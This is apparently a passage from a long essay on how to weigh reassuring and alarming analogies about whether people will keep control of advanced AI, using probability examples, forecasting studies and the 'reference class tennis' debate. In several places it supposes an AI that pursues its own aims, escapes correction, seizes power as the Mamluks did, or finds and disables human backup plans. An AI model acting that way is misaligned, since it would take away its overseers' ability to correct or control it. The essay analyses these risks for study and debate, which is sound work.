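Combining analogies carries a similar risk, because each usually matches only one feature of AI. People control oxen, which are much stronger than they are, and sheepdogs, which are clever and make their own decisions. It doesn't follow that people could control an animal as strong as an ox and cleverer than its owner. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such a combination when they argue that superintelligence would present several engineering difficulties at once. Their argument needs evidence about the combination, and neither side can get that from the separate cases.

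Despite these exceptions, more varied evidence gave more support in most of the situations Claveau and Grenier examined. They conclude that the preference for variety is at best a rule of thumb.

### Choosing an analogy that removes a rival explanation

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* offers a more practical test. New evidence is usefully different if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier evidence left open.

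The example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen from *Clarkia pulchella*. He first suspected that the grains' unusual size and shape caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. To test whether only living matter moved this way, he tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and they moved as well. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Scientists eventually concluded that invisible molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles.

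Most of these experiments were nearly identical, and many could have gone wrong for the same reasons. They were valuable because each change between them ruled out a particular rival explanation.

In the reassuring analogies, people may have kept control only because the technology couldn't plan. Adding the telephone to electricity and calculators doesn't test that explanation, because telephones can't plan either. Adding an industry run by determined owners rules it out, but regulators may have controlled that industry only because they were about as clever as the owners. The next useful case would be one in which less capable people controlled more capable ones for a long time. Shareholders do this to some extent with executives, and voters with experts, although the executives and experts aren't more capable at everything.

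In the alarming analogies, the weaker side may have lost because it never had a chance to shape the stronger one. Gorillas didn't raise the first humans, and adding the conquest of the Inca Empire doesn't help, because the Incas didn't train the Spaniards. Egypt's Mamluks are a better addition because their rulers did shape them. They were slave soldiers whom the sultans bought as boys and trained for loyalty, and in 1250 they killed the sultan and took power. Their case leaves open whether a ruler who could inspect the soldiers' minds, or test thousands of copies of each one, would have done better.

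### Analogies that people pick because they fit

So far we have ignored the fact that somebody chose the four analogies, which is a second reason to give their agreement less weight. If an advocate could have found four fitting cases whatever the truth about AI, then finding them is equally likely whether AI is safe or not. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the list is not evidence either way.

The size of the discount depends on how widely the advocate searched. If we keep the invented probability of 0.5 and ignore the shared flaw, the ratio is 16 when the advocate names four cases before examining them and all four support "safe". If the advocate examines eight cases and reports four that fit, the ratio is only about 1.6, because at least four of the eight would fit 64 per cent of the time even if AI were unsafe. With twenty cases to choose from, at least four would fit more than 99 per cent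 of the time, and the ratio is barely above 1.

The four published cases could be identical in all three situations, so to tell which one we are in, we would have to know how many others the advocate passed over. The advocate may have passed them over honestly, since people tend to remember cases that illustrate a view they already hold.

Matthew Barnett made this complaint in a 2024 essay against most analogies for AI risk. He collected ten, among them an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and a sorcerer's apprentice, and argued that advocates often choose them for the picture they create. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could still tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy and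 which usually turns out friendly. The chimpanzee example shows that careful raising can fail, but choosing it over the dog isn't evidence that failure is likely.

Barnett found a similar alternative to comparing AI training with evolution, which is to compare it with the learning a person does over a lifetime. Barnett also pointed out that people worried about AI are quick to find faults in reassuring comparisons, such as the one between AI and Google Maps, and asked them to be as strict with their own.

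In the discussion below the essay, one reader defended the chimpanzee analogy as a reply to people who assume that treating an AI well will make it good, as good parenting helps a child. That is a fair use, because a single counterexample refutes a claim that something always works. Another suggestion was to pair every analogy with a plausible opposite and explain where AI lies between them. This would at least make the choice of analogy visible, but a chimpanzee and a golden retriever are still two hand-picked animals, so the pair is no evidence of how most animals turn out.

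Barnett preferred detailed arguments about AI itself, and expected AI systems to be shaped by people, trained on human culture and useful to society. A critic replied that calling this a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends hides the reasoning instead of replacing it. Future AI doesn't exist yet, so Barnett also had to decide which present features would continue. This doesn't justify the analogies, but it shows that people can pick which trends to extrapolate as easily as they pick which animals to compare AI to.

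*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) is the largest recent collection of alarming comparisons. Miller describes thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and pairs each with cases in which a similar pattern has already done serious harm. The takeover cases include the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, the small kingdom of Portugal forcing its terms on much larger states, and the rabbits that overran Australia. For the risk that people can't switch off a system they depend on, Miller uses banks that were too big to fail and an old, insecure protocol that still directs most internet traffic.

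Miller's stated aim was to show that these worries follow patterns already found in the world and aren't pure fantasy. The collection achieves this, because one case is enough to show that something can happen. But Miller chose the cases because they had ended badly, so their number is very weak evidence of how often such situations end badly. During the same centuries, a Chinese fleet drove off the Portuguese at Tunmen in 1521, and Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Miller agreed in a comment that the article would have been stronger if it had included successful defences.

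Miller also wrote the essay with extensive help from AI and said it would have been impossible otherwise. This matters for the second discount because a long list of precedents used to be some evidence of long study. Now anyone can ask an AI system for fifty historical cases in which a weaker party lost control, or for fifty in which it kept control.

Lists of past technology panics have the same problem, because they leave out the alarms that proved right. People usually call an alarm a "panic" only after deciding that it was exaggerated. When Andreessen and Baule compare the fear of AI to earlier panics, they assume that this fear is exaggerated too, which is what they need to prove.

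### Define the class first, then take every case

The remedy for selection is to decide which cases count before looking at how they turned out, and then to include all of them. Barnett thinks analogies can be part of a serious argument if someone searches for all the relevant examples and works out how often each result occurred. Epidemiologists have a similar rule. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose complementary approaches in advance and then interpret the results together.

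A published list can serve as the class if its compilers had some other purpose. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, including the domestication of plants, writing, iron, printing, the steam engine, electricity, the internet and nanotechnology. They drew up the list to explain long-run economic growth, well before the present dispute, so they had no reason to favour either side.

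The next step is to write down an outcome for each case, such as whether the technology itself ever acted to defeat the people in charge of it. The answer seems to be no in all 24 cases. This is better evidence than four hand-picked inventions, because nobody could have left out an awkward case. But the sample is small. If each such technology had a one in twenty chance of escaping control, there would still be a 29 per cent chance of seeing no escapes among 24.

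If we ask instead whether societies became unable to give the technology up, the answer is probably yes for most of the list. Farming, the first item, fed populations much too large to return to hunting and gathering, and a modern city could hardly manage a month without electricity. The same 24 cases therefore give a reassuring count for active loss of control and a much less reassuring one for dependence, which can lead to passive loss. Dependence alone isn't a loss of control, since people who can't live without electricity can still decide how to generate it. Anyone counting the cases would have to choose which of these two outcomes to count, and reasonable people could choose differently.

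Other judgements also remain:

- **Membership.** Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar included the factory system and lean production, which are ways of organising work. Many economists concentrate on just three cases: steam, electricity and information technology.
- **Success.** The compilers chose technologies that had transformed economies or seemed about to. The list therefore can't tell us how often a promising technology comes to nothing.
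- **Relevance.** Apart from domesticated animals, almost nothing on the list had aims of its own. Taking every case removes the discount for selection, but the shared flaw is still there.

The same procedure would improve the other lists. To study alarms, someone could take every warning about a new product in one medical journal between 1900 and 1950 and check how many were correct. Ecologists have already tried something similar for invasive species. In the 1990s, Mark Williamson proposed a "tens rule", under which about one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Later studies found much higher rates for some groups, including mammals and birds. Either way, Australia's rabbits were not a typical result of importing a species, though people may reasonably worry about a rare result if it is bad enough.

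### The case for many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick and Holden Karnofsky have both given good reasons for relying on several weak arguments, though the two discounts could make the practice seem foolish.

Sinick, who trained as a mathematician, argued in a 2013 essay that many weak arguments are usually a better guide than one relatively strong argument. A single valid proof is enough in mathematics, but in other fields even an impressive argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, and someone who relies on that argument alone has no other support for their conclusion.

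Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related distinction in 2014. "Sequence thinking" means breaking a question into steps, making a best guess at each, and accepting whatever follows. "Cluster thinking" means asking what several perspectives imply about the question and weighing them against one another. A perspective that rests on shaky assumptions gets limited weight, however dramatic its conclusion. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was useful for developing ideas but favoured cluster thinking for making decisions, because one bad assumption is less likely to ruin its result.

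An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose a strong argument has a likelihood ratio of 10 if it is sound, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw and would have seemed just as convincing if its conclusion were false. Allowing for that chance, its ratio is about 3.6. Five independent weak arguments with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 7.6, about twice that of the strong argument. But if there is also a 20 per cent chance that the five share a flaw that would make them all seem just as convincing if their conclusion were false, their combined ratio falls to about 3.3, slightly below that of the strong argument.

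Buying a used car illustrates both conditions. A clean service record, a quiet engine, low mileage and a good report from a mechanic are each weak evidence that the car is sound. Together they are quite strong evidence if they come from independent sources. If the seller forged the record, turned back the mileage and recommended the mechanic, the evidence all depends on the seller's honesty and really counts as one piece. Even if the seller did none of this, but mentioned only the four good facts out of thirty, the buyer should ask about the other twenty-six.

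Cluster thinking is therefore still useful after the first discount if at least some of the arguments would fail for different reasons, and after the second if the person collecting them would have reported any that pointed the other way. *Evidence Triangulation in Health Research* (2025) describes the good case, in which the studies rest on different assumptions, so consistent results put a conclusion on "much sturdier ground".

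Neither the usual reassuring set nor the usual alarming set meets these conditions. A careful cluster thinker would treat the comparisons with electricity, calculators and other inanimate inventions as roughly one perspective on human control, and give separate weight to regulated industries. They would also treat the alarming comparisons with evolution, gorillas and engineering that can't be repaired as roughly one perspective, because all three assume an agent that can't be corrected. The lessons about secrecy and rivalry from nuclear history don't assume such an agent, so they would count separately.

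## Weigh two sets that disagree

After the two discounts, each side has roughly one piece of evidence about whether people will keep control of AI, and the two pieces support opposite answers. Before combining them, we need to know why they conflict. Suppose one thermometer shows 20 and another shows 68. If the first is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit, they show the same temperature, and their average, 44, is wrong on both scales.

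### Conflict needs different rules from agreement

Triangulation works when independent methods agree on a conclusion, which philosophers then call robust. Stegenga (2009) argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that this reasoning gives no guidance when the methods disagree. In such cases robustness is "worse than useless", because having several kinds of evidence creates the problem.

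Stegenga's main example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to think people caught it only by contact, from large droplets and contaminated surfaces. They had seen almost no outbreaks that spread over long distances, and doctors and nurses rarely caught it from patients unless they cared for them closely. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air. They pointed to a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger infected many others, to experiments in the 1960s in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters, and to mathematical models of sneezes. Each group had several kinds of evidence, so asking for varied evidence couldn't settle the matter.

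Stegenga calls evidence inconsistent when one experiment supports a claim and another supports its opposite, and incongruous when the experiments measure different things, so that we need further assumptions to tell whether they conflict. Most of the AI analogies are incongruous. For example, the electricity analogy concerns pace, while the gorilla analogy concerns power.

*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (Hey 2015) replies to Stegenga, drawing on clinical research to defend robustness as an aim of inquiry. On this view, researchers can work towards agreement before they have it. That seems right, but they still need to know what to work on.

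In *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024) suggest looking for the cause of the conflict, which may be isolated mistakes, random noise or systematic bias. Researchers can correct mistakes, and more data reduces noise. But if two groups keep getting opposite results however much data they collect, at least one is probably biased, and averaging their results won't remove the bias. The disagreement between the reassuring and alarming analogies looks like it comes from systematic bias.

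### Calling it a draw

The simplest response is to say that the two sets cancel out. This has some appeal because it stops either side from claiming more than its analogies can support and avoids inventing weights that nobody can check.

If the evidence on each side is equally strong, we should keep whatever probability of safety we had before hearing it, rather than move to 50 per cent. Someone who started with a 1 per cent risk of losing control and someone who started with 40 per cent can agree that the analogies are a draw and both keep their original estimates.

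Treating the two sets as tied can also end the inquiry too soon. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros note that suspending judgement is sensible while more data come in, but that waiting doesn't help when the conflict comes from bias. The two sets may also be useful under different conditions. A map of London and a map of Paris disagree about where the river bends, but someone who can find out which city they are in will know which map to use.

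### Counting the analogies

Another approach is to count the analogies in each set. Others can check the count, and counting stops people from dismissing every case they dislike. But it is hard to decide what qualifies as a single analogy.

Suppose we start with a 10 per cent risk that people will lose control, give every analogy the invented error rate of 0.5 from the earlier example, and treat them all as independent. We leave out nuclear weapons because many of the lessons from them don't depend on AI being an agent. The four reassuring analogies multiply the odds of safety by 16, and the three remaining alarming ones divide them by 8, so the odds double and the risk falls to about 5 per cent. But Yudkowsky and Soares's engineering analogy combines three cases: space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. If we count them separately, there are five alarming analogies, and the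 risk rises to about 18 per cent even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

Combining evidence may pose a more general problem. In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking while meeting a few reasonable-sounding conditions. *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* (Stegenga, 2013) proves a similar theorem about combining different kinds of evidence into an overall verdict.

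Trouble can arise, for example, when we use each of three kinds of evidence to rank three outcomes: people keep control of AI, lose it gradually, or lose it suddenly.

| | Most supported | Second | Least supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of evidence | Keep control | Lose it gradually | Lose it suddenly |
| Second kind | Lose it gradually | Lose it suddenly | Keep control |
| Third kind | Lose it suddenly | Keep control | Lose it gradually |

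The evidence favours keeping control over losing it gradually, a gradual loss over a sudden one, and a sudden loss over keeping control, each by two to one. A majority count therefore can't rank the three outcomes.

Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, objects that combining evidence differs in relevant ways from combining votes, and that the theorem directs attention to the wrong issues. One difference is that an election gives every voter the same weight because that is fair, but fairness doesn't require us to give every analogy the same weight. If we know that one kind of evidence is much more reliable than another, we can give the more reliable kind more weight and break the circle. So the theorem is a good reason not to count analogies as if they were votes, but a weaker reason to give up on combining evidence.

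### Weighting cases by their similarity

Unlike the other approaches, weighting has had some experimental tests. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others listed analogous cases, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, which makes it harder for experts to explain away the cases that don't suit them.

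Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

The gain looks useful, but the samples were small. In Green (2003), *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, an earlier thesis on the same approach, 41 experts made 60 forecasts alone with structured analogies and 96 with unaided judgement. They were right 45 per cent of the time with structured analogies and about a third of the time with unaided judgement. With only 60 forecasts, the true rate for structured analogies could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 58 per cent. The 60 per cent figure comes from a smaller group of experts who were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others in more than their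 analogies.

Green also tested a method that used no analogies. Nearly 500 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts, and their decisions matched the real ones 62 per cent of the time. So even in this setting, careful analogies did worse than role-playing.

Forecasters' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a release about a companion study, 28 per cent of 68 forecasts made with high confidence were right, compared with 41 per cent of 35 made with low confidence. A commentator's certainty that AI is like a new species, or like electricity, should probably count for little.

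Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested larger sets of cases in business in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. Their first study was about private-equity investment, in which firms buy stakes in companies and hope to sell them at a profit. Forecasts from a reference class of analogous investments did better than forecasts from a few cases the decision-maker already knew.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an experiment with a private-equity investment team. Team members first forecast the return on a current investment by working through its plan step by step. Their median forecast was about 50 per cent. They then compared the investment with categories of similar ones, and found that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The comparison shows that the team expected an unusually high return. It doesn't prove them wrong, because the investment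 was still under way.

In their second study, Lovallo and colleagues used a method they call similarity-based forecasting to predict how much films would earn. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes the method. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each of 19 new films, including the plot and the stars, and judged how similar the film was to earlier ones. The forecast for each new film was the average of the earlier films' revenues, weighted toward the more similar films.

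For example, suppose three earlier films earned 20, 60 and 100 million dollars, and their weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The forecast is 12 + 18 + 10 = 40 million dollars. A producer who thinks only of the third film will expect 100 million. This mistake is realistic. The head of a major studio told the McKinsey writers that a typical forecast used one comparable film, and that the most the studio head had ever used was two.

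On average, the weighted forecasts were twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression, a statistical method that predicts revenue from measured features of a film. They were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

These results support using several cases instead of one favourite, and letting someone other than the advocate combine them. They don't tell us much about how accurate the same methods would be for AI, because nobody can list dozens of cases in which people kept or lost control of a machine more capable than themselves. A forecaster of film revenue has hundreds of earlier films with known revenues, and finds out within months whether the forecast was right. Even a war can have a decent reference class. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, took little more than 36 hours to compile 53 counterinsurgency conflicts,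 with their strategies and outcomes, to compare with Iraq.

Similarity is also harder to judge. A filmgoer knows from experience that a film's genre and stars affect who buys a ticket, but nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent AI. Even in ordinary project management, forecasters have to decide what "similar" means before they can choose their cases, as *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* points out. Someone who thinks the important similarity is that companies design and sell AI will give most of the weight to electricity, while someone who thinks it is the ability to make plans will give most of it to gorillas. Weighting the analogies is better than counting them because it makes this choice visible, but the choice then almost entirely determines the result.

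### Replacing analogies with a causal model

If similarity depends on what causes what, we might do better to describe the causes directly. Courtney and colleagues recommend this when managers understand what makes a decision succeed. McDonald's knows how traffic, local population, property prices and nearby competitors affect a new American restaurant, so it can build a financial model from them. It has no such model for how customers will react to public anger about obesity, so Courtney and colleagues suggest that it study how companies in industries such as tobacco, firearms and gambling dealt with similar hostility.

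Their test is whether someone can confidently write down a set of "if-then" statements. Both sides of the AI dispute can write some. Narayanan and Kapoor's chain goes from capability to power to a loss of control, and Yudkowsky and Soares's goes from unwanted aims to great power to a failure that people can't repair. These arguments are easier to criticise than a remark about gorillas, because a reader can accept one step, reject the next, and ask what experiment would test it.

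But neither side knows enough to attach reliable numbers to the links in the model. When people estimate how likely a very capable system is to get power that nobody meant to give it, they often think of cases, such as how firms treat a useful but risky tool or how clever people get round rules. This brings the analogies back into the model, where they are harder to notice. Courtney and colleagues also warn that managers overestimate how well they understand an uncertain situation, and suggest checking even a good model against similar cases.

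By their rules, very capable AI falls in the same category as the obesity problem, because nobody has a full causal model or can list the possible outcomes with confidence. They recommend using cases for such decisions, but AI has no close ones. A sensible compromise is to use causal reasoning to identify which features matter and use the analogies to check particular causal links. For instance, electricity can test the link between a working technology and its economic effects, and the steamboat industry can test the link between visible accidents and regulation.

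### Finding the fact on which the sets divide

When lines of evidence remain in conflict, Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recommend tracing each one step by step from the raw data to the conclusion and looking for where they diverge. One of their examples is the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that a large aluminium bar in his laboratory had detected them. Other laboratories built similar detectors, and many found nothing.

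Weber's group sensed the vibrations with crystals glued to the bar, while others used capacitors. The groups also used different electronics and different formulas for separating a signal from random noise. In one check, Weber reported matching signals from two laboratories, but a mix-up over time zones meant the recordings were four hours apart. Physicists could investigate each difference between the experiments, which told them much more than continuing to count the laboratories on each side would have. The question of whether the waves exist was settled only in 2015, when a new and far more sensitive kind of instrument detected them.

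Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros add that the two groups may address different questions. As the four claims showed, this is partly true of the AI analogies. But once we narrow the dispute to human control, we can trace both lines of reasoning.

The reassuring analogies compare AI to past machines, which people controlled at least partly because the machines couldn't plan, while the alarming one compares AI to humans, who pursued their own plans at gorillas' expense. Both accounts of the past can be true. The two sides disagree about whether advanced AI will be a goal-directed agent.

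### A joint example

We can put that question into a formula, again with invented numbers. Let *g* be the probability that advanced AI is a goal-directed agent. If it is, only three alarming analogies are informative: evolution, a more capable species and engineering without repairs. The four reassuring analogies would support "safe" whether or not AI is safe. If AI isn't an agent, only the reassuring analogies are informative, and the alarming ones would support "unsafe" either way. As before, an informative alarming analogy always supports "unsafe" if AI is unsafe, but also does so half the time if AI is safe. The reverse holds for informative reassuring analogies.

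We observe four analogies that support "safe" and three that support "unsafe". There are two ways to get this result if AI is in fact safe:

1. AI isn't an agent, with probability 1 − *g*. The result is then certain.
2. AI is an agent, with probability *g*, and all three alarming analogies happen to be wrong. The chance of that is 0.5³, or one in eight.

If AI is unsafe, the two ways are reversed. The result is certain if AI is an agent. If it isn't, all four reassuring analogies must be wrong, which has a chance of 0.5⁴, or one in sixteen. The likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe is therefore

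((1 − *g*) + *g* × 0.5³) / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × 0.5⁴).

At *g* = 0.5, this ratio is 0.5625 divided by 0.53125, or about 1.06. The two sets almost cancel out, so a starting risk of 10 per cent falls only to about 9.5 per cent. At *g* = 0.3 the ratio is about 2.1 and the risk falls to 4.9 per cent. At *g* = 0.7 the ratio is about 0.54 and the risk rises to 17 per cent.

Adding analogies makes much less difference. If we keep *g* at 0.5 and increase the reassuring set from four to a hundred, the risk falls from 9.5 to 9.0 per cent. If we increase the alarming set to a hundred instead, it rises to 10.6 per cent. Someone who wants to change another person's mind would do better to bring evidence about *g*.

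One of the model's faults is that it gives AI the same starting risk whether or not it is an agent, although most people who worry about losing control of AI do so because they expect it to be an agent. If the starting risk were 20 per cent for an agent and 2 per cent otherwise, the average risk before the analogies would be 7.4, 11 and 14.6 per cent for the three values of *g*, and the analogies would raise it to about 7.8, 15.7 and 27.8 per cent.

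A less obvious fault is that the formula treats the analogies as evidence about *g*. If AI were an agent that stayed under control, at least one alarming analogy would probably have supported "safe". Since none does, the formula lowers the probability that AI is an agent, from 50 to 19 per cent at a starting risk of 10 per cent. This makes no sense, because the fate of gorillas can't show that AI lacks aims. We can avoid the problem by working out the risk separately for an agent and a non-agent, then averaging the two with *g* held fixed, which gives much higher results.

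| Probability that AI is an agent | Starting risk 10% in both cases | Starting risk 20% if an agent, 2% if not | Starting risk 10%, with *g* held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 15.7% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 27.8% | 33% |

The columns differ too much for anyone to quote any of these figures as the risk from AI. In every column, though, the risk rises steeply with *g*. With *g* fixed, extra alarming analogies matter more than they did before, but no number of them can raise the risk much above *g*.

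Other faults are harder to fix. Agency comes in degrees, so a system might plan well for an hour and then lose track of its aim, or pursue an aim only while a customer is paying for it. An AI agent isn't necessarily dangerous, since people may still be able to correct it. AI could also be dangerous without being an agent. Governments could race to deploy military systems they don't understand, or a small group could use obedient AI to build a weapon.

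### Why an even balance doesn't show safety

At *g* = 0.5, in the first version of the model, the two sets of analogies nearly cancel out, but the remaining risk is still 9.5 per cent. That is reason to keep worrying, since few people would board an aeroplane with about a one in ten chance of crashing, even if the arguments for and against its safety were evenly matched.

Stegenga's influenza case also illustrates that what to believe and what to do are separate questions. Health departments had to recommend masks for hospital workers before anyone knew how the virus would spread in a pandemic. If it travelled through the air, workers would need filtering masks, which are expensive and cumbersome and have to fit each person's face. If it spread only by contact, cheap surgical masks would do. In 2007 the UK's Department of Health said the "balance of evidence" favoured droplets and contact.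 Stegenga objects that the guidance didn't explain how anyone had weighed that evidence.

The department also had to consider how much harm each mistake would do. Unnecessary filtering masks would waste money and make nurses uncomfortable, but many nurses could be hospitalized if they wore surgical masks and the virus was airborne. Because the second mistake was so much worse, it could make sense to buy the filtering masks even if the virus probably didn't travel through the air.

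People who fear AI make the same argument on a larger scale. Suppose losing control would do 1,000 units of harm, and a precaution would remove a fifth of the risk. In the first version of the model, the precaution would prevent on average about 10 units of harm if *g* is 0.3, 19 if it is 0.5, and 34 if it is 0.7. A precaution with a downside of 5 units is worth taking at all three values, and one with a downside of 25 is worth taking only at the highest. A very large loss can therefore justify some precautions against an unlikely event, but not all.

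Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that drastic precautions can also harm people. They argue that measures designed for superintelligence that people can barely control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They expect such a technology to cause ordinary harms in a capitalist society, including inequality, and measures that leave AI in the hands of a few companies or governments could add to that inequality.

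They also consider concentrated power dangerous in itself. Their example is a single AI agent that runs almost every consumer device, so that one failure destroys data everywhere. If a few approved companies ran all advanced AI, society would depend heavily on each of them. In the worked example, at *g* = 0.5, the precaution lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points. If it also created a new 2 per cent risk of an equally bad disaster, it would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing.

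This reply is stronger than a complaint about cost. The argument from unequal stakes works easily when the choice is between risking a catastrophe and accepting some expense and inconvenience, but much less well when both options carry a small chance of catastrophe. For example, a body powerful enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere might itself escape democratic control. Someone could then multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss to justify either creating that body or forbidding it.

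Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and to rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. Resilience is society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. A hospital that can return to paper records for a week is more resilient than one that can't, whether its AI system fails because of a bug, a criminal or the system's own hidden aim. Spreading control among many organisations also adds resilience, because one failure then does less damage.

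Measures like these make sense at any plausible value of *g*, and many of them are cheap, so people on both sides should want them. But resilience depends on people still being able to recover. A hospital with a backup plan can wait out a software failure, but the plan is much less useful against a system that can find and disable it. Someone who puts *g* at 0.7 and doubts that people could correct such an agent will want stronger measures before it exists, perhaps including the delay until 2040 that the AI Futures Project proposes. Someone who puts *g* at 0.3 will see that delay as losing fifteen years of medical and economic progress and giving a worrying amount of power to whoever enforces it.

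## Tell whether the dispute is only reference-class tennis

Weighting the analogies by similarity gave a result that depends almost entirely on which similarity people think matters. A sceptic could say that the whole dispute comes down to that choice and is only reference-class tennis, in which each side answers the other's class of past cases with its own and there is no way to decide between them. If the sceptic is right, there was little point in testing and weighing the analogies.

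### Where the phrase came from

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of argument before he had a name for it. In October 2005, on a mailing list for people interested in future technology, he and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, were discussing a paper about forecasting co-written by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman had once helped to design a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. The team expected to finish in about two years. Then a member who knew of similar projects recalled that about 40 per cent had never been finished and the rest had taken at least seven years, and the team ended up taking eight.

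Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, accepted the lesson about school courses because anyone could see which past projects to look up. He denied that predictions of when AI would arrive had such an obvious reference class. Hanson had suggested using past predictions of events that the predictors had called unprecedented. Yudkowsky asked why the class shouldn't instead be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He argued that if you already have an answer in mind, it will affect which class seems relevant and which instances you remember. You are then picking analogies to support a conclusion, he said, even if you present them as statistics.

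Replying under the same title, Hanson (2005) warned against rejecting crude comparisons with past cases because they are imperfect. People reason so badly about the details of their own case that even a crude comparison is usually a big improvement. Simple formulas that add up a few factors often beat expert intuition, even though they oversimplify the world. These are good reasons to look for a reference class, but they don't help anyone choose one. Two crude classes could both beat detailed reasoning on average and still give opposite answers about AI.

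The phrase seems to date from November 2009. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), a LessWrong user called taw asked how to judge a scientific warning that belongs to several classes with different records, such as mainstream science and predictions of doom. Yudkowsky remarked in the discussion below the post that a striking number of disputes between would-be rationalists "end in a game of reference class tennis". He explained that people learn to recognise a kind of situation from examples, without knowing quite how they do it, and point to cases that look similar when they have to justify the hunch. So people who argue this way may be honest. Yudkowsky's own rule was to stop comparing cases and look for causes inside the thing itself.

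Another reader objected that this is often too difficult. A sixteen-year-old in a classroom can't count the protons in an atom of gold, so they have to decide which authorities to trust. taw thought that even a fairly bad reference class was far more reliable than the best detailed reasoning anyone could realistically expect.

A reader called Bongo then gave a simple example of the problem. If you meet a bear, it is a land mammal, and most land mammals aren't dangerous, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, which makes them even less dangerous than land mammals, and brought up the class of animals "bigger than me". This added a third class but no information about bears. In practice we can ignore all three classes because people have met many bears, but nobody has met a superintelligent AI.

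### One event, three forecasts

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, gave the example of the singularity, by which he meant a point at which AI begins to improve itself and soon far exceeds human ability. Three people could put this event in three different reference classes.

| Player | Reference class | Past members | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious prophecies, among others | It won't happen |
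| Hanson | Sudden jumps in the rate of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The economy will double every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | Fundamental changes in how complex designs arise | The origin of life, the start of human design | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious |

Hanson supported his reference class with growth data. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 150, 270 and 60 times faster at the three transitions. Forecasts can differ even within this one class. Simply dividing 15 years by each of those ratios gives a next doubling time of about three to fourteen weeks, while Hanson's extrapolation gave one to two weeks.

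taw had put the success rate of new-world beliefs at zero. Readers replied that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world, so the rate is zero only if we leave that out.

Yudkowsky complained that all three players could explain any outcome afterwards. If AI improved itself explosively, people would say it had been like the origin of life, not the invention of farming. If the economy sped up instead, they would say the reverse. If nothing happened, they would say it had been like a failed prophecy.

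Yudkowsky contrasted this with an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who described exactly where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups actually finished about three days before. Past cases are a good guide here because each new shopper is much like the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought that people were using the credibility of such experiments to support comparisons between AI and farming, which are not alike in this way.

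Hanson found this unfair, since he had spent more time than most people on the details of Yudkowsky's arguments and had never meant one projection to end the discussion. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussions, but pointed to a passage in which Hanson told readers to "expect to hear excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. It is hard to argue with someone who has already called your reasons excuses. But as one commenter on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* pointed out, calling something a conversation-halter very often halts the conversation. Calling a dispute "tennis" can also halt it.

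### Comparing classes by their record

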